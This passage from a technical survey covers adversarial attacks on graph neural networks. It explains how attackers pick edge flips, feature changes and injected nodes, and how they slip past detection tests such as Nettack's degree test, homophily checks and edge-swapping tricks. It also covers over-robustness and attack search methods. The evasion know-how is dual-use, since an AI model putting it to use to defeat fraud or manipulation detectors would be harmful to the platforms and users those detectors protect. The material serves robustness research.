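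Whether the attacker has to buy links depends partly on the model. A GCN that ignores link direction treats following a famous account the same as being followed by it, so the attacker can follow the account for free instead of paying a lot to be followed by it.

The unrestricted attacker is still useful as a worst case, because a model that withstands every set of Δ edge flips also withstands any of those sets that a few hijacked accounts could make. But high error rates under arbitrary flips may overstate the danger from a real fraudster.

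Robustness to edge flips does not guarantee robustness to new nodes. An edge flip can only connect a node to features already in the graph, but a new node can have features that no existing node has. In the toy graph, the model still classifies v correctly after any two flips. Connecting v to a single new node with score −3, if the allowed range includes that score, gives (2.2 − 3)/4 = −0.2, and the model misclassifies v.

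## Constraints meant to keep the change unnoticed

With a budget of 399 flips on Cora-ML, an attacker could add 399 links to a paper that had five, and anyone who sorted the papers by number of links would notice. Zügner and colleagues wanted altered graphs to look realistic even when the data are hard to attack and the attacker needs a large budget Δ. They admit only graphs that preserve two statistics, the degree distribution and the co-occurrence of words. Later studies proposed other statistics.

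### The degree-distribution test

In many real networks, most nodes have few links and a few nodes have very many. The degrees in such networks roughly follow a power law, in which the share of nodes with degree d is proportional to d^(−α). The larger the exponent α, the rarer the well-connected nodes. Nettack uses a test from Bessi (2015), *Two samples test for discrete power-law distributions*, to compare the hypothesis that the degrees in G and G′ come from the same power law with the hypothesis that each graph's degrees come from a separate one.

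The attacker first estimates the exponent for a graph:

α ≈ 1 + n / Σ ln( d_u / (d_min − ½) ),

where the sum covers the n nodes with a degree of at least d_min. Nodes with fewer links do not count, because a power law often fits only the larger values. The attacker does this for G, for G′ and for the two lists of degrees pooled together, which gives three exponents. The next step is to measure how well each exponent fits its list, using the log-likelihood

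LL = n ln α + n α ln d_min − (α + 1) Σ ln d_u.

The test statistic compares the separate fits with the joint one:

Λ = 2 ( LL_G + LL_G′ − LL_pooled ).

Λ is close to zero if one exponent fits both lists as well as two separate exponents do. A flip is allowed only if Λ stays below about 0.004 afterwards. Λ compares the modified graph with the original graph, not with the graph before the latest flip.

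The 2018 paper printed a plus sign before (α + 1) instead of a minus sign. Zügner and colleagues list this as an error on their project page and corrected the code in December 2021. Bessi's log-likelihood has the same error, although the product formula just above it implies a minus sign.

The test can reject an attack that adds only two links to a graph of 1,000 nodes. If 600 of the nodes have two links, 300 have four and 100 have eight, and d_min = 2, the exponent is 2.5767. Connecting two of the two-link nodes lowers the exponent to 2.5746 and gives Λ = 0.0014, so the flip is allowed. Connecting two other such nodes as well would raise Λ to 0.0057, which is too high. But if the attacker also deletes a link between two nodes with four links each, Λ falls to 0.0024, and all three flips together are allowed.

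The test uses only two numbers from each graph, the number of nodes it counts and the sum of the logarithms of their degrees. An attacker can therefore offset an insertion with a deletion elsewhere, which is why three flips can pass where two fail. Nettack can also update both numbers after each candidate flip without going through the graph again, so the test takes little computation.

The slack grows more slowly with graph size than a percentage budget does. In a graph with 100,000 nodes and the same mix of degrees, the attacker could add 16 such links without offsetting them, while a budget of 5% of the edges would grow from 80 flips to 8,000. To use the whole budget on a large graph, the attacker has to balance insertions against deletions.

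The formulas are approximate in two ways. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) derives the estimate of α for large d_min, but most nodes in citation networks have only a few links. Also, the first formula estimates α for a law that falls as d^(−α), while the second applies it to one that falls as d^(−(α+1)). In the example, this mismatch lowers Λ by about 8%. The wrong sign had a larger effect and would have given 0.0035 instead of 0.0014 for the first flip.

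### Why the threshold is 0.004

If both lists of degrees are long and come from the same power law, Λ follows a χ² distribution with one degree of freedom, because the separate explanation has two exponents and the joint one has one. Such a variable is the square of a standard normal variable, which lies within 0.0627 of zero with a probability of 5%. Since 0.0627² = 0.0039, two lists from the same power law would give a Λ above the threshold 95% of the time.

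Statisticians usually conclude that two samples differ only if p is below 0.05, which here means a Λ above 1.96² = 3.84. Zügner and colleagues instead required the altered graph to have a p-value of at least 0.95. They reasoned that someone looking for manipulation worries most about missing it. The probability of a miss is hard to calculate here, but it generally falls as the probability of a false alarm rises, so they accepted a very high rate of false alarms.

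Nettack's threshold is demanding for independent samples. In an example from Bessi, two samples of 100,000 values from the same power law gave Λ = 0.0065 and p = 0.936, so they would have failed Nettack's test. Samples from power laws with exponents of 2 and 2.05 gave Λ = 149.5.

However, the altered graph G′ is not an independent sample, because it starts as a copy of G with Λ = 0 and keeps most of its degrees. A very small Λ is therefore normal, and the 95% does not give the share of attacks that the test would catch.

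In practice the rule did little to hinder the attack, which still succeeded under Nettack's constraints. When Zügner and colleagues ran Nettack without them, Λ kept growing with the number of changes.

### Which words an attacker may add

A similar test on word frequencies would miss an obvious oddity, such as an altered paper containing two words that have never appeared in the same paper before, because the frequencies would hardly change. Zügner and colleagues therefore look at which words occur together. Deleting a word creates no new combination, so the rule does not restrict deletions.

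The rule uses a network of words, in which two words share a link if at least one paper in G contains both. Let R_u be the set of words in the original description of node u. A random walker starts at a random word in R_u and takes one step to a random linked word. The probability of arriving at a new word i is

p(i | R_u) = (1/|R_u|) Σ C_ij / n_j, summed over the words j in R_u,

where C_ij is 1 if i and j share a link and 0 otherwise, and n_j is the number of words linked to j. The attacker may add i only if this probability exceeds a threshold σ, which is half of the largest possible value, (1/|R_u|) Σ 1/n_j.

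Suppose a paper contains "bayesian", which has occurred with 20 other words, "inference", which has occurred with 30, and "results", which has occurred with 1,000. The largest possible probability is (1/20 + 1/30 + 1/1,000)/3 = 0.0281, and σ is half of that, 0.0141.

| The new word has occurred with | Probability | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| All three words | 0.0281 | Yes |
| "bayesian" only | 0.0167 | Yes |
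| "inference" and "results" | 0.0114 | No |
| "results" only | 0.0003 | No |

Common words have almost no influence, because nearly every word has occurred with them. The result depends mostly on specific words, and here a single paper that contains both "bayesian" and the new word is enough to allow the new word.

Zügner and colleagues list the words that Nettack changed most often on Cora. Without the rule, these included "david" in neural network papers and "chemical" in papers on probabilistic models, though neither word had occurred in any paper of the class where it was changed. With the rule, the words changed in neural network papers included "probability", "bayesian" and "probabilistic", which had occurred in 38, 28 and 25 papers of that class. But "observations" is on both lists for neural networks, and even with the rule Nettack changed "acquisition" in theory papers, where it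 had occurred only once.

The rule also allows some of the unusual word combinations it was meant to prevent. In the example, it allows a word that has occurred with "bayesian" but never with "inference". Nettack also checks each new word only against the original description, so two added words may never have occurred together.

None of these constraints work for real-valued features. Attacks on nodes with attached text limit changes to the text instead. In *S-GAP* (2026), the attacker may revise the target's text only if it stays similar to the original, and may add or delete at most two edges at the target.

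### Isolated nodes and degree assortativity

In Metattack, Zügner and Günnemann kept the degree test and added a rule that no node may lose its last link. The degree test only counts nodes with at least d_min links, so if d_min is 2, it does not register the change in a one-link node's degree when that link is removed. An attacker can still cut two nodes off from the rest of the graph as long as they remain linked to each other.

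*Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* objects that many attacks simply assume a small budget to be unnoticeable, and proposes degree assortativity as a measure of the disturbance. Assortativity, r, is the correlation between the degrees at the two ends of a link. It is positive if well-connected nodes tend to link to each other and negative if they tend to link to nodes with few links. The proposed measure, Degree Assortativity Change (DAC), is

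DAC = average of |r_G − r_G′| over the targets, divided by r_G,

with a separate altered graph for each target. The table gives DAC in per cent for direct attacks with a budget equal to the target's degree. GradArgmax is the gradient attack of Dai and colleagues, here in a version that can also add links.

| Attack | Citeseer | Cora | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradArgmax | 7.9 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Nettack | 3.2 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
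| SGA | 3.4 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

DAC is a poor guide to the damage an attack does. On Cora, SGA changed assortativity by 0.17% and lowered a GCN's accuracy on the targets from 83.5% to 2.1%. DAC also shrinks as the graph grows. On Reddit, where the average target has about 100 links and so receives about 100 flips, SGA's DAC was 0.00025%. Because the formula divides by r_G, DAC is very large for graphs whose assortativity is close to zero, and negative if r_G is negative. DAC was proposed as a measurement and has no threshold, so it does not restrict Φ(G).

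### Homophily for new nodes

Attackers who add nodes can choose the new nodes' features freely, and the most damaging features tend to be unlike those of the target. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* measures this with a version of homophily that uses features instead of classes, because the attacker does not know all the classes:

h_u = cos( X_u , Σ X_j / √(d_j d_u) ), summed over the neighbours j of u.

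The cosine h is 1 if a node's features point in the same direction as the weighted sum of its neighbours' features. Suppose a target with the features (1, 0) has two neighbours with the same features, and all neighbours have the same degree. Then h = 1. Adding a neighbour with the features (0, 3) lowers h to 2/√13 ≈ 0.55, while adding one with (0.8, 0.6) lowers it only to about 0.98.

An attack is homophily-unnoticeable if the distribution of h over all nodes shifts by no more than a set amount. Unlike the degree test, this does not work as a rule that the attacker checks before each change. An attacker who optimises features without regard to homophily ends up with new nodes so unlike their neighbours that the rule would strip out every new link. The paper instead adds the average homophily of the new nodes to the attacker's objective:

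maximise attack loss + λ · average of h over the new nodes,

where λ sets how much blending in is worth.

The paper checks the result using defences that delete links between dissimilar nodes, such as GNNGuard. It argues that an attack that gets past them has roughly met the homophily condition. Under idealised assumptions, it proves that against such a defence, node injection that ignores homophily does no more damage than the edge insertions it imitates. Without a defence, such injection does more damage. In experiments with 38 defence models on six data sets, injection attacks with the homophily term clearly outperformed earlier ones.

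Fang and colleagues point out that an attack can preserve homophily and still distort the degree distribution or give new nodes features outside the normal range.

A homophily check can also fail to detect added nodes. In *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024), the attacker attached real users from other graphs to a social network graph without changing their features. No altered test graph had lower homophily than the training graphs, and for some models a larger budget raised homophily. The task was to classify whole graphs, but homophily is measured the same way for node classification.

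### Swapping the ends of edges

In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch and colleagues object that an attacker can obey rules of this kind and still turn a graph in which most links join nodes of the same class into one in which most links join different classes. The attacker repeatedly picks a link i–j inside one class and a link u–v inside another, and replaces them with i–v and u–j. Any swap of this form leaves the degrees of all four nodes unchanged, so Λ stays at zero and no node becomes isolated.

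In the toy graph, the attacker picks a link between two nodes with score −1 and swaps one of its ends with an end of one of v's links. This replaces a neighbor of v with score 1 by one with score −1, so v's average falls from 0.733 to (0.2 + 1 − 1)/3 = 0.067. A second swap lowers it to (0.2 − 1 − 1)/3 = −0.6, and the model misclassifies v, although every node still has as many links as before.

Assortativity is no harder to preserve. If i has as many links as u, and j as many as v, the swap leaves the number of links between nodes of any two degrees unchanged, so DAC is zero. Many such pairs exist, because most nodes have only a few links. No equally simple trick preserves homophily, but Gosch and colleagues argue informally that an attacker can link the target to nodes of another class whose features resemble its own. A large graph usually has enough such nodes. They add that attacks that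 only flip edges barely change the homophily distribution anyway.

They also tested the degree rule by running Nettack with and without it on synthetic graphs with power-law degrees. The rule had almost no effect on how much of a model's apparent robustness came from changes that altered a node's true class, the subject of the next section.

### One filter among several

The objection shows that such rules do not preserve a graph on their own, but in practice they are not used alone. Nettack combines its two rules with a budget and a set of attacker nodes, and the budget severely limits swapping. Each swap takes four flips (two deletions and two insertions), so the two swaps in the toy graph use eight flips, while an attacker without the degree rule needs three. On Cora-ML, a budget of 399 flips allows 99 swaps, which replace 198 of the 7,981 links. Swapping every link once would take about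 16,000 flips.

Additional constraints can catch changes that a single one misses. *Structack* (2021) suggests testing local clustering coefficients as well as degrees. A node's clustering coefficient is the share of pairs of its neighbours that are themselves linked, so that they form a triangle with the node. Large-scale random edge swaps break up these triangles, so a clustering test would probably detect a completely rewired graph.

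Each rule only removes graphs from Φ(G), so a defender can leave the rules out to be cautious. Some recent work on defences, such as *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge*, does this. An attack that succeeds under more rules is a stronger result.

### What detectors and people notice

Recent evidence suggests that the rules do little to make an attack hard to notice. In *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, Jo, Hwang and colleagues (2025) examined four tests that compare a clean and an altered graph: two on degrees, including Nettack's, one on clustering coefficients and one on homophily. They ran PGD on Cora with four times the intended budget to get candidate flips, then selected the required number one at a time, always choosing the flip that kept the test score lowest.

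The scores fell by 64% to 100% compared with an ordinary PGD attack, and by at least 97% for three of the four tests. The attack lost at most two percentage points of its effect, and for two of the tests it became stronger. With this selection, the scores stayed close to zero until the attacker had changed between 5% and 12% of the edges. No test reached significance at p = 0.05 before 10% of the edges had changed. For the degree test, this threshold is much looser than Nettack's 0.004, so the result does not show that Nettack's version would have allowed the same edge flips.

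All four tests also need the clean graph, but a defender who has it could subtract A from A′ and list every flip without statistics. Jo and colleagues therefore also built LEO, a detector that uses only the altered graph. LEO learns to tell existing links from random unlinked pairs, ignoring the links that look least plausible during training, and then scores every link.

The table shows how well LEO and three simpler scores separate real links from the false ones that Metattack added with a budget of 10% of the edges. Each figure is the probability that a random real link scores higher than a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

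| Score based on | Cora | Citeseer | Cora-ML | Chameleon | Squirrel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degrees | 0.549 | 0.461 | 0.646 | 0.950 | 0.969 |
| Homophily | 0.682 | 0.649 | 0.763 | 0.765 | 0.622 |
| Similarity of the two nodes' features | 0.840 | 0.886 | 0.791 | 0.554 | 0.454 |
| LEO | 0.894 | 0.893 | 0.856 | 0.963 | 0.970 |

On Cora and Citeseer, node degrees are almost useless for detecting the links Metattack adds, while feature similarity, which the degree test does not measure, is very useful. The reverse is true on the two Wikipedia networks. No single statistic would have been the right one to preserve on all five graphs.

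Small attacks are hard to find even when a detector separates false links from real ones well. Suppose it catches 60% of false links and wrongly flags 5% of real ones. If an attacker adds two links to Cora, which has 5,278 links in this version, the detector flags about 264 real links and one or two false ones. Detection is more useful against global attacks, where deleting the links with the lowest LEO scores improved the accuracy of GNNs trained on the altered graphs, including a GNN designed to resist attacks.

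Evidence on whether people notice the changes is much thinner and mostly concerns text. *ZeroGAR* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on graph models, mainly uses a language model to rewrite node texts. It notes that the results may not always be imperceptible enough, so it also includes attacks such as TextFooler, which replace individual words and try to keep the meaning. In *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Graph-LLMs* (2025), three trained students rated altered sentences from 1 to 5 for coherence, fluency and grammar, in random order and without knowing which method had produced them. They judged the language, which is easier to get right than the content, so a sentence about chemistry in a paper on probabilistic models could earn a 5 and still look out of place to anyone who knows the field.

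## Whether a small change keeps the true class

If an attacker links a paper with two citations to three papers on another topic, a model that changes its prediction may be right to do so. The usual definition counts every such change as an error. This makes sense only if every admissible graph leaves the target's true class as it was:

Ω(G′)_v = Ω(G)_v for every G′ in Φ(G),

where Ω is an imaginary oracle that returns the true class. Most papers leave this assumption unstated. The definition of robustness in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*, for example, sets no condition on the class.

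In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch and colleagues doubt that a small change keeps a node's true class, because most nodes have few links. A paper in Cora has on average 3.16 links to papers of its own class and 0.74 to papers of other classes. With three new links to another class, the average paper would have more links outside its class than within it.

For images, one can test the assumption that a small change keeps the true class by asking people what they see. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, altered handwritten digits to change what people see in them. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. When every pixel could change by up to 0.3, slightly more than the 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues had allowed, an automated method changed the label people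 gave to 21% of the digits. At 0.4 it changed 37%, and alterations made by hand changed 88%.

One defended model was proven to classify 87% of test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4. On the altered digits, its labels matched people's in 60% of cases for the automated changes and 12% for the manual ones. The proof was valid, but it guaranteed that the model would still label a digit as a 3 even when the change had turned it into a 5.

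Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance which always places inputs of the same class closer together than inputs of different classes is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. With such a distance, one could classify any input by its nearest labelled example. The same argument applies to distances that count flips.

### Adversarial and over-robust examples

Since nobody has the oracle, Gosch and colleagues replace it with a reference classifier g, which stands in for the truth. They took the idea from Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, where the reference for images is human vision. A graph G′ in Φ(G) is an adversarial example for the model f at node v if

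f(G)_v = g(G)_v, g(G′)_v = g(G)_v and f(G′)_v ≠ g(G)_v.

The model is right on the clean graph, the true class stays the same, and the model changes its prediction anyway. G′ is an over-robust example if

f(G)_v = g(G)_v, g(G′)_v ≠ g(G)_v and f(G′)_v = g(G)_v.

Here the true class changes but the model's prediction does not. Both definitions leave out nodes that the model misclassifies on the clean graph, because those errors already lower its ordinary accuracy.

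| | The model keeps its prediction | The model changes its prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The true class stays the same | Robust | Adversarial example |
| The true class changes | Over-robust example | Correct, if there are only two classes |

With three or more classes, the model could also switch to a third class that is wrong as well, which neither definition covers.

A constant classifier that predicts "neural networks" for every paper shows why both definitions are necessary. Its predictions never change, so it has no adversarial examples on any graph and would count as perfectly robust under that definition alone. But it is over-robust at every neural network paper whose true class the attacker can change. Models that ignore links, such as GNNGuard after it had deleted every edge in Chameleon, have a milder form of the same problem.

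### A synthetic graph with a known answer

To get a reference classifier that is certain to be the best possible, Gosch and colleagues generated their own graphs with a contextual stochastic block model. The model creates a graph in three steps:

1. Toss a fair coin for each node to choose one of two classes.
2. Draw the node's features from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution around the centre of its class.
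3. Link each pair of nodes with probability p if they share a class and q if they do not.

Gosch and colleagues generated graphs with 1,000 nodes and set p = 0.63% and q = 0.15%, so that a node has about as many links of each kind as a paper in Cora. The parameter K is the distance between the two class centres in standard deviations, so a larger K makes the classes easier to tell apart by their features. For each K they generated ten training graphs, then added a new node to each graph 1,000 times and classified it each time.

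The reference g is the Bayes-optimal classifier, which picks the most likely class given the features, the links and the known classes of the other nodes. No classifier makes fewer errors on average. At K = 0.1, it classifies 50.8% of new nodes correctly from their features alone, barely above chance, and 89.7% with the links. At K = 1.0, the figures are 68.4% and 91.7%. At K = 5.0, they are 99.3% and 99.8%, so the links add little.

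For this model one can write the decision of g almost exactly as a sum. Let s be the number of v's neighbours in class 1 and o the number in class 0. Let t be the position of v's features on the line between the two class centres, in standard deviations from the midpoint. The logarithm of the odds that v belongs to class 1 is then

K · t + 1.44 · (s − o),

and g picks class 1 if the sum is positive. The number 1.44 is ln( p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p)) ). The formula leaves out the pairs without a link, whose small contributions nearly cancel when the classes are equally large.

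Deleting a link to a node of the same class and adding one to a node of the other class each move the sum by 1.44. Gosch and colleagues prove that no other sequence of link changes alters the class in fewer steps. The features of a typical node in class 1 contribute K²/2 to the sum. At K = 1 that is 0.5, about a third of the effect of one link, and at K = 4 it is 8, more than the effect of five links.

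The target v in the toy graph has two neighbours with the score 1. If both belong to class 1, K is 1 and v has typical features, the sum is 0.5 + 2 × 1.44 = 3.38. It falls to 1.94 after one hostile flip, 0.50 after two and −0.94 after three. The toy model also changes its prediction at the third flip, which is correct when measured against g, and a model that kept its prediction would be over-robust. The same holds for any number of neighbours of class 1, so the toy model's apparent collapse under a budget of the degree plus two consists entirely of correct changes in prediction.

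### How many nodes can change class

Gosch and colleagues linked each new node to as many nodes of the other class as the budget allowed, then checked whether this changed g's decision. The table gives the percentage of nodes for which it did.

| Flips allowed at the node | K = 0.1 | K = 1.0 | K = 2.0 | K = 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.3 | 9.1 | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 35.9 | 25.7 | 14.1 | 2.2 |
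| 3 | 58.5 | 46.8 | 28.8 | 5.1 |
| The degree | 75.7 | 55.4 | 39.6 | 9.0 |
| The degree plus two | 100 | 99.4 | 80.5 | 24.8 |

At K = 1.0, a single edge is enough to change the true class of 9.1% of the nodes, and three are enough for almost half. Under Nettack's budget of the degree plus two, nearly every node can change class, because after that many insertions it has at least two more neighbours in the other class than in its old one. This contributes at least 2.88 to the sum against the old class, and at K = 1.0 features are rarely strong enough to outweigh that.

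These are percentages of nodes, and the share of altered graphs in which the class changes is much smaller. For example, if v changes class only when three new links all lead to the other class, and half of all nodes belong to that class, then v changes class in about one in eight graphs with three new links at v. But an attacker doesn't pick graphs at random. Links to another class are also the most likely to make a model misclassify v, so the attacker's search favors graphs in Φ(G) where the assumption fails.

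Global budgets without local limits are no safer, because they allow even more flips at a single node.

### Over-robustness in trained models

To measure how much of a model's robustness lies beyond the change of class, Gosch and colleagues count the flips that each prediction withstands, divide by the node's degree and average over the nodes. They call the result R(f). They then count only flips that leave the decision of g unchanged, which gives R(f, g). The over-robust share is

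R_over = 1 − R(f, g) / R(f).

Suppose a classifier's prediction for a node with four links stays the same through four edge flips, but the node's true class changes at the third. Only the first two flips count as robustness, so half of the measured robustness is over-robustness.

The table gives this share as a percentage at K = 0.5, with a budget equal to the node's degree. The first attack, ℓ2-weak, links the target to the nodes of the other class whose features are most similar to its own. GR-BCD, a greedy attack related to PR-BCD, uses the victim model's gradients.

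| Attack | Network that ignores links | GCN | GCN with label propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2-weak | 35.6 | 30.3 | 20.9 |
| DICE | 35.0 | 29.2 | 20.0 |
| SGA | 36.4 | 16.9 | 6.2 |
| Nettack | 26.4 | 11.4 | 3.6 |
| GR-BCD | – | 7.6 | 1.9 |

The network that ignores links withstands every edge flip, so it has the same over-robustness as a perfectly robust model would. Under ℓ2-weak, the GCN comes close to that level. The new neighbours have features similar to the target's, and the GCN cannot detect that they belong to the other class because its input contains the other nodes' features and links but not their labels.

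Label propagation supplies those labels. It starts with a matrix Y that records the known classes and repeatedly mixes each node's row with those of its neighbours:

F_t = α D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2) F_(t−1) + (1 − α) Y,

where D holds the degrees and α, between 0 and 1, sets the influence of the neighbours. For nodes without a known label, Gosch and colleagues put the GCN's predicted probabilities into Y. This lowered the over-robust share from 30.3% to 20.9% and raised accuracy on clean graphs from 71.5% to 86.1%.

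The 30.3% comes from a GCN that uses the links badly, since at K = 0.5 label propagation alone reaches 89.2% accuracy and the Bayes-optimal classifier 90.3%. At K = 2.0, where the GCN reaches 90.8% and the best possible accuracy is 94.7%, the over-robust share is 14.1% under ℓ2-weak and 0.8% under Nettack.

The share falls under stronger attacks because they usually fool the model before the true class changes, so little of its robustness extends beyond that point. The 11.4% for Nettack therefore doesn't mean that the GCN follows class changes better than the ℓ2-weak result suggests. Both rows describe the same model, which is too sensitive to some flips and too insensitive to others.

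### Robustness without a loss of accuracy

Work on images had suggested that a classifier must give up accuracy to become robust. Suggala and colleagues trace this to the old definition, which penalises a classifier for changing its prediction even where the true class changes. Gosch and colleagues carry their argument over to graphs. For a new node v, they look for the model that minimises

P_err(f) + λ₁ P_adv(f) + λ₂ P_over(f), with λ₁ and λ₂ at least 0.

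P_err is the probability that f misclassifies the node. P_adv and P_over are the probabilities that the attacker can find an adversarial example and an over-robust example for it, respectively. If g is Bayes-optimal and the models under consideration include a Bayes-optimal one, then every minimiser is Bayes-optimal, whatever the weights.

A Bayes-optimal f makes the same decisions as g, so it has no adversarial or over-robust examples and the last two terms are zero. Any model that disagrees with f on a set of graphs with positive probability has a larger P_err, and its other two terms cannot be negative, so its total is larger.

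The theorem requires that the training graph be fully labelled, that the test node arrive after training, and that exact ties between classes have probability zero. Two Bayes-optimal classifiers could also disagree on graphs that never occur naturally, but edge flips cannot produce such graphs in the block model, where every pattern of links is possible.

Two of the conditions are hard to meet in practice. First, common GNNs may be unable to represent a Bayes-optimal classifier, a question that Gosch and colleagues leave open. Second, g must be Bayes-optimal, but any g available for real data is only an approximation. Suggala and colleagues show that the trade-off returns in that case, because the robustness terms pull the model towards the errors of g.

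Suggala and colleagues also consider dropping the condition that the true class stays the same. Their result then requires a margin, meaning that no two inputs within the budget of each other have different most likely classes. In the block model with K = 1.0, a single flip violates this for 9.1% of nodes. Training a classifier on such graphs for conventional robustness can therefore reduce accuracy, because it teaches the classifier to keep the old class where another has become more likely.

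Accuracy has to remain part of the objective. Gosch and colleagues prove this with a classifier that always predicts the opposite of g in a two-class problem. Because it never agrees with g on a clean graph, neither definition ever applies to it, so it scores perfectly on both kinds of robustness despite having the highest possible error rate.

### Real graphs

Nobody can measure over-robustness directly on Cora-ML, because its Bayes-optimal classifier is unknown. Gosch and colleagues instead linked test papers to similar papers from one other class, one at a time, until a GCN changed its prediction. For papers that started with one link, the median prediction survived more than ten added links. When the GCN had only 20 labelled nodes per class and the new links led to the class that was hardest to reach, predictions for nodes that started with one link survived more than 40 added links on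 average on each of four citation networks.

Label propagation lowered these numbers on Cora-ML while accuracy stayed about the same (86.7% against 87.1% for the GCN in the setting with many labels). Gosch and colleagues conjecture that the most robust predictions are over-robust. In the block model, a budget of the degree plus two can change the class of nearly every node at K = 1.0 and of about half at K = 3.0. For a paper with one real citation, that budget is three, so ten false citations far exceed it. However, the block model matches Cora's links but not its features. Cora has 1,433 words and seven classes, and no experiment shows which K it corresponds to. If a paper's words reveal its topic as clearly as features do at K = 4, many of the most robust predictions may be correct.

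It is also debatable whether false links can change a node's class at all. A paper on neural networks is still about neural networks after someone adds ten citations to genetics papers, and a fraudster who links to honest accounts for cover is still a fraudster. Under the definition of Gosch and colleagues, a model that still flags the fraudster once its links suggest it is honest counts as over-robust. Their g gives the most likely class assuming that the block model produced every link. If an attacker added some of the links, that assumption is false, and the best decision would give suspicious links less weight. The definition fits better where links partly define the class, as with community membership in a social network.

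This matters less for comparing models if the attack is strong. With Nettack and GR-BCD, conventional robustness ranked the models in nearly the same order as robustness corrected for changes of class, and only models with very similar scores changed places. With DICE, label propagation was by far the least robust method on the conventional measure. After the correction, it was the most robust for K up to 0.5, because most of its changed predictions were for nodes whose class had also changed. Even SGA, which is only slightly weaker than Nettack, altered the rankings. Comparing models with a weak attack can therefore favour those that rely least on the graph.

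Later work has mainly addressed the problem with tighter budgets, such as the limit of half a node's degree in Gosch and colleagues' study of adversarial training. That limit doesn't guarantee that the class is unchanged, since it still allows one edge flip at a node with two edges. It may also be stricter than necessary where features are informative, since at K = 4.0 even a budget equal to the degree changes the class of only 9.0% of nodes.

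Other studies still use substitutes for the true class. *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026), which attacks links and text together, proves that its changes barely move the homophily of the whole graph and presents this as a guarantee of stealth. But homophily averaged over thousands of nodes is a poor measure of the change around one target. Three false links are less than 0.06% of the edges in Cora, but they can outnumber the real links of a paper that has only two.

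## Finding the worst graph within the budget, or proving there is none

With a budget of 399 flips on Cora-ML, the admissible set Φ(G) contains far too many graphs to check one by one. An attacker can search only a tiny part of it and has to respect every limit while searching. Proving that a prediction is safe is harder, because the proof has to cover every graph in Φ(G).

### One change at a time

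Nettack is a greedy search that, at each step, makes the one edge flip or word change that raises the surrogate's objective most. It stops when it has used its budget of Δ changes. The node pairs that the attacker controls and the words that the co-occurrence rule allows stay the same throughout, so Nettack computes them only once. The degree test depends on earlier flips, so Nettack repeats it for every candidate at every step.

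Each step is fast because a single flip changes very little in the surrogate. While the features stay fixed, the scores of the target v depend only on the row of v in Â², whose entries say how much each node u contributes. For two different nodes,

[Â²]_vu = ( A_vu/d̃_u + A_vu/d̃_v + Σ A_vk A_ku / d̃_k ) / √(d̃_v d̃_u),

where d̃ is a node's degree plus one and the sum covers all other nodes k. A flip between m and n changes only the degrees of m and n and the link between them, so at most a handful of terms change, however large the graph is. Suppose v and u have d̃ = 3 and d̃ = 2, and their only connection is a shared neighbour k with four links. The entry is (1/5)/√6 = 0.082. If the attacker gives k a fifth link, the entry falls to (1/6)/√6 = 0.068, and no other term in the formula needs recomputing.

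The total work grows in proportion to Δ · |S| · (N · t + D), where S is the set of attacker nodes, t is the number of nodes within two links of the target, and D is the number of words. A direct attack on Cora-ML compares at most 2,809 flips and 2,879 word changes per step.

A greedy search never takes back a change, so it can miss the worst graph. In the toy graph, the first two steps each link v to a node with score −1, and the output falls to 0.04. The best third step deletes a neighbour and gives −0.2. But deleting both neighbours and adding one link gives −0.4, the lowest output possible with three flips. To reach that graph, the attacker would have to undo one of the first two insertions.

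Greedy attacks are convenient because, as Mujkanovic and colleagues point out, an attack with budget Δ also contains an attack for every smaller budget. To attack single nodes, they ran a greedy search on the victim model itself, trying every possible flip at each step. PGD and Nettack rarely beat this brute-force search.

### Flips as probabilities

The PGD attack of Xu and colleagues adjusts all possible flips together. Each pair of nodes gets a weight between 0 and 1, and the attacker repeats two steps. The first moves the weights in the direction that raises the attacker's loss. This often pushes their total above Δ, so the second step, called projection, replaces them with the closest weights that the budget allows. If the first step produced the weights a_i, the projected weights are

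p_i = clip( a_i − μ ),

where clip turns negative numbers into 0 and numbers above 1 into 1. If the clipped weights already fit the budget, μ is 0. Otherwise μ is the number that makes them add up to exactly Δ.

Suppose three possible flips have weights 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and Δ = 1. The weights add up to 2, which exceeds Δ by 1, so the projection subtracts 1/3 from each and leaves about 0.57, 0.37 and 0.07. If the third weight were 0.2, subtracting an equal share of the excess would make it negative. The projection instead sets it to 0 and subtracts 0.3 from each of the other two, leaving 0.6, 0.4 and 0.

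Nobody knows in advance which weights will reach 0, so Xu and colleagues find μ by bisection. They try the middle of an interval that must contain μ, check whether the total is too high or too low, and keep the half that contains μ. In the first example the interval runs from −0.6 to 0.9, and 11 halvings locate μ to within 0.001.

At the end, the attacker draws sets of flips at random, using the weights as probabilities. The relaxed budget limits only the average number of flips. In the first example, the expected number is 1, but a draw contains no flips 26% of the time, one flip 50% of the time, and two or three flips 24% of the time. The attacker therefore has to discard every draw with more than Δ flips and keep the most damaging of the rest. When a large budget is spread over many small weights, nearly half of the draws exceed it.

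The search also optimises a graph with fractional links, which cannot exist in practice. In the toy graph, a new link with weight 0.5 to a node with score −1 gives an output of 1.7/3.5 = 0.486. If the attacker instead adds the full link with probability one half, the output is either 0.733 or 0.3, with an average of 0.517. The fractional graph is therefore slightly worse for the model than the real graphs drawn from it are on average. Drawing more samples helps the attacker find a good one but does not remove this difference.

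### Large graphs and local limits

PGD stores a weight for every pair of nodes. PubMed has 194 million pairs, and according to Geisler and colleagues, an attack on it that uses the full matrix needs around 20 GB of memory. A graph with 2.5 million nodes has about 3 trillion pairs, so the weights alone would take about 12 terabytes at four bytes each.

PR-BCD, their alternative, works on a small random block of pairs at a time:

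1. Draw b pairs of nodes at random and treat the weight of every other pair as zero.
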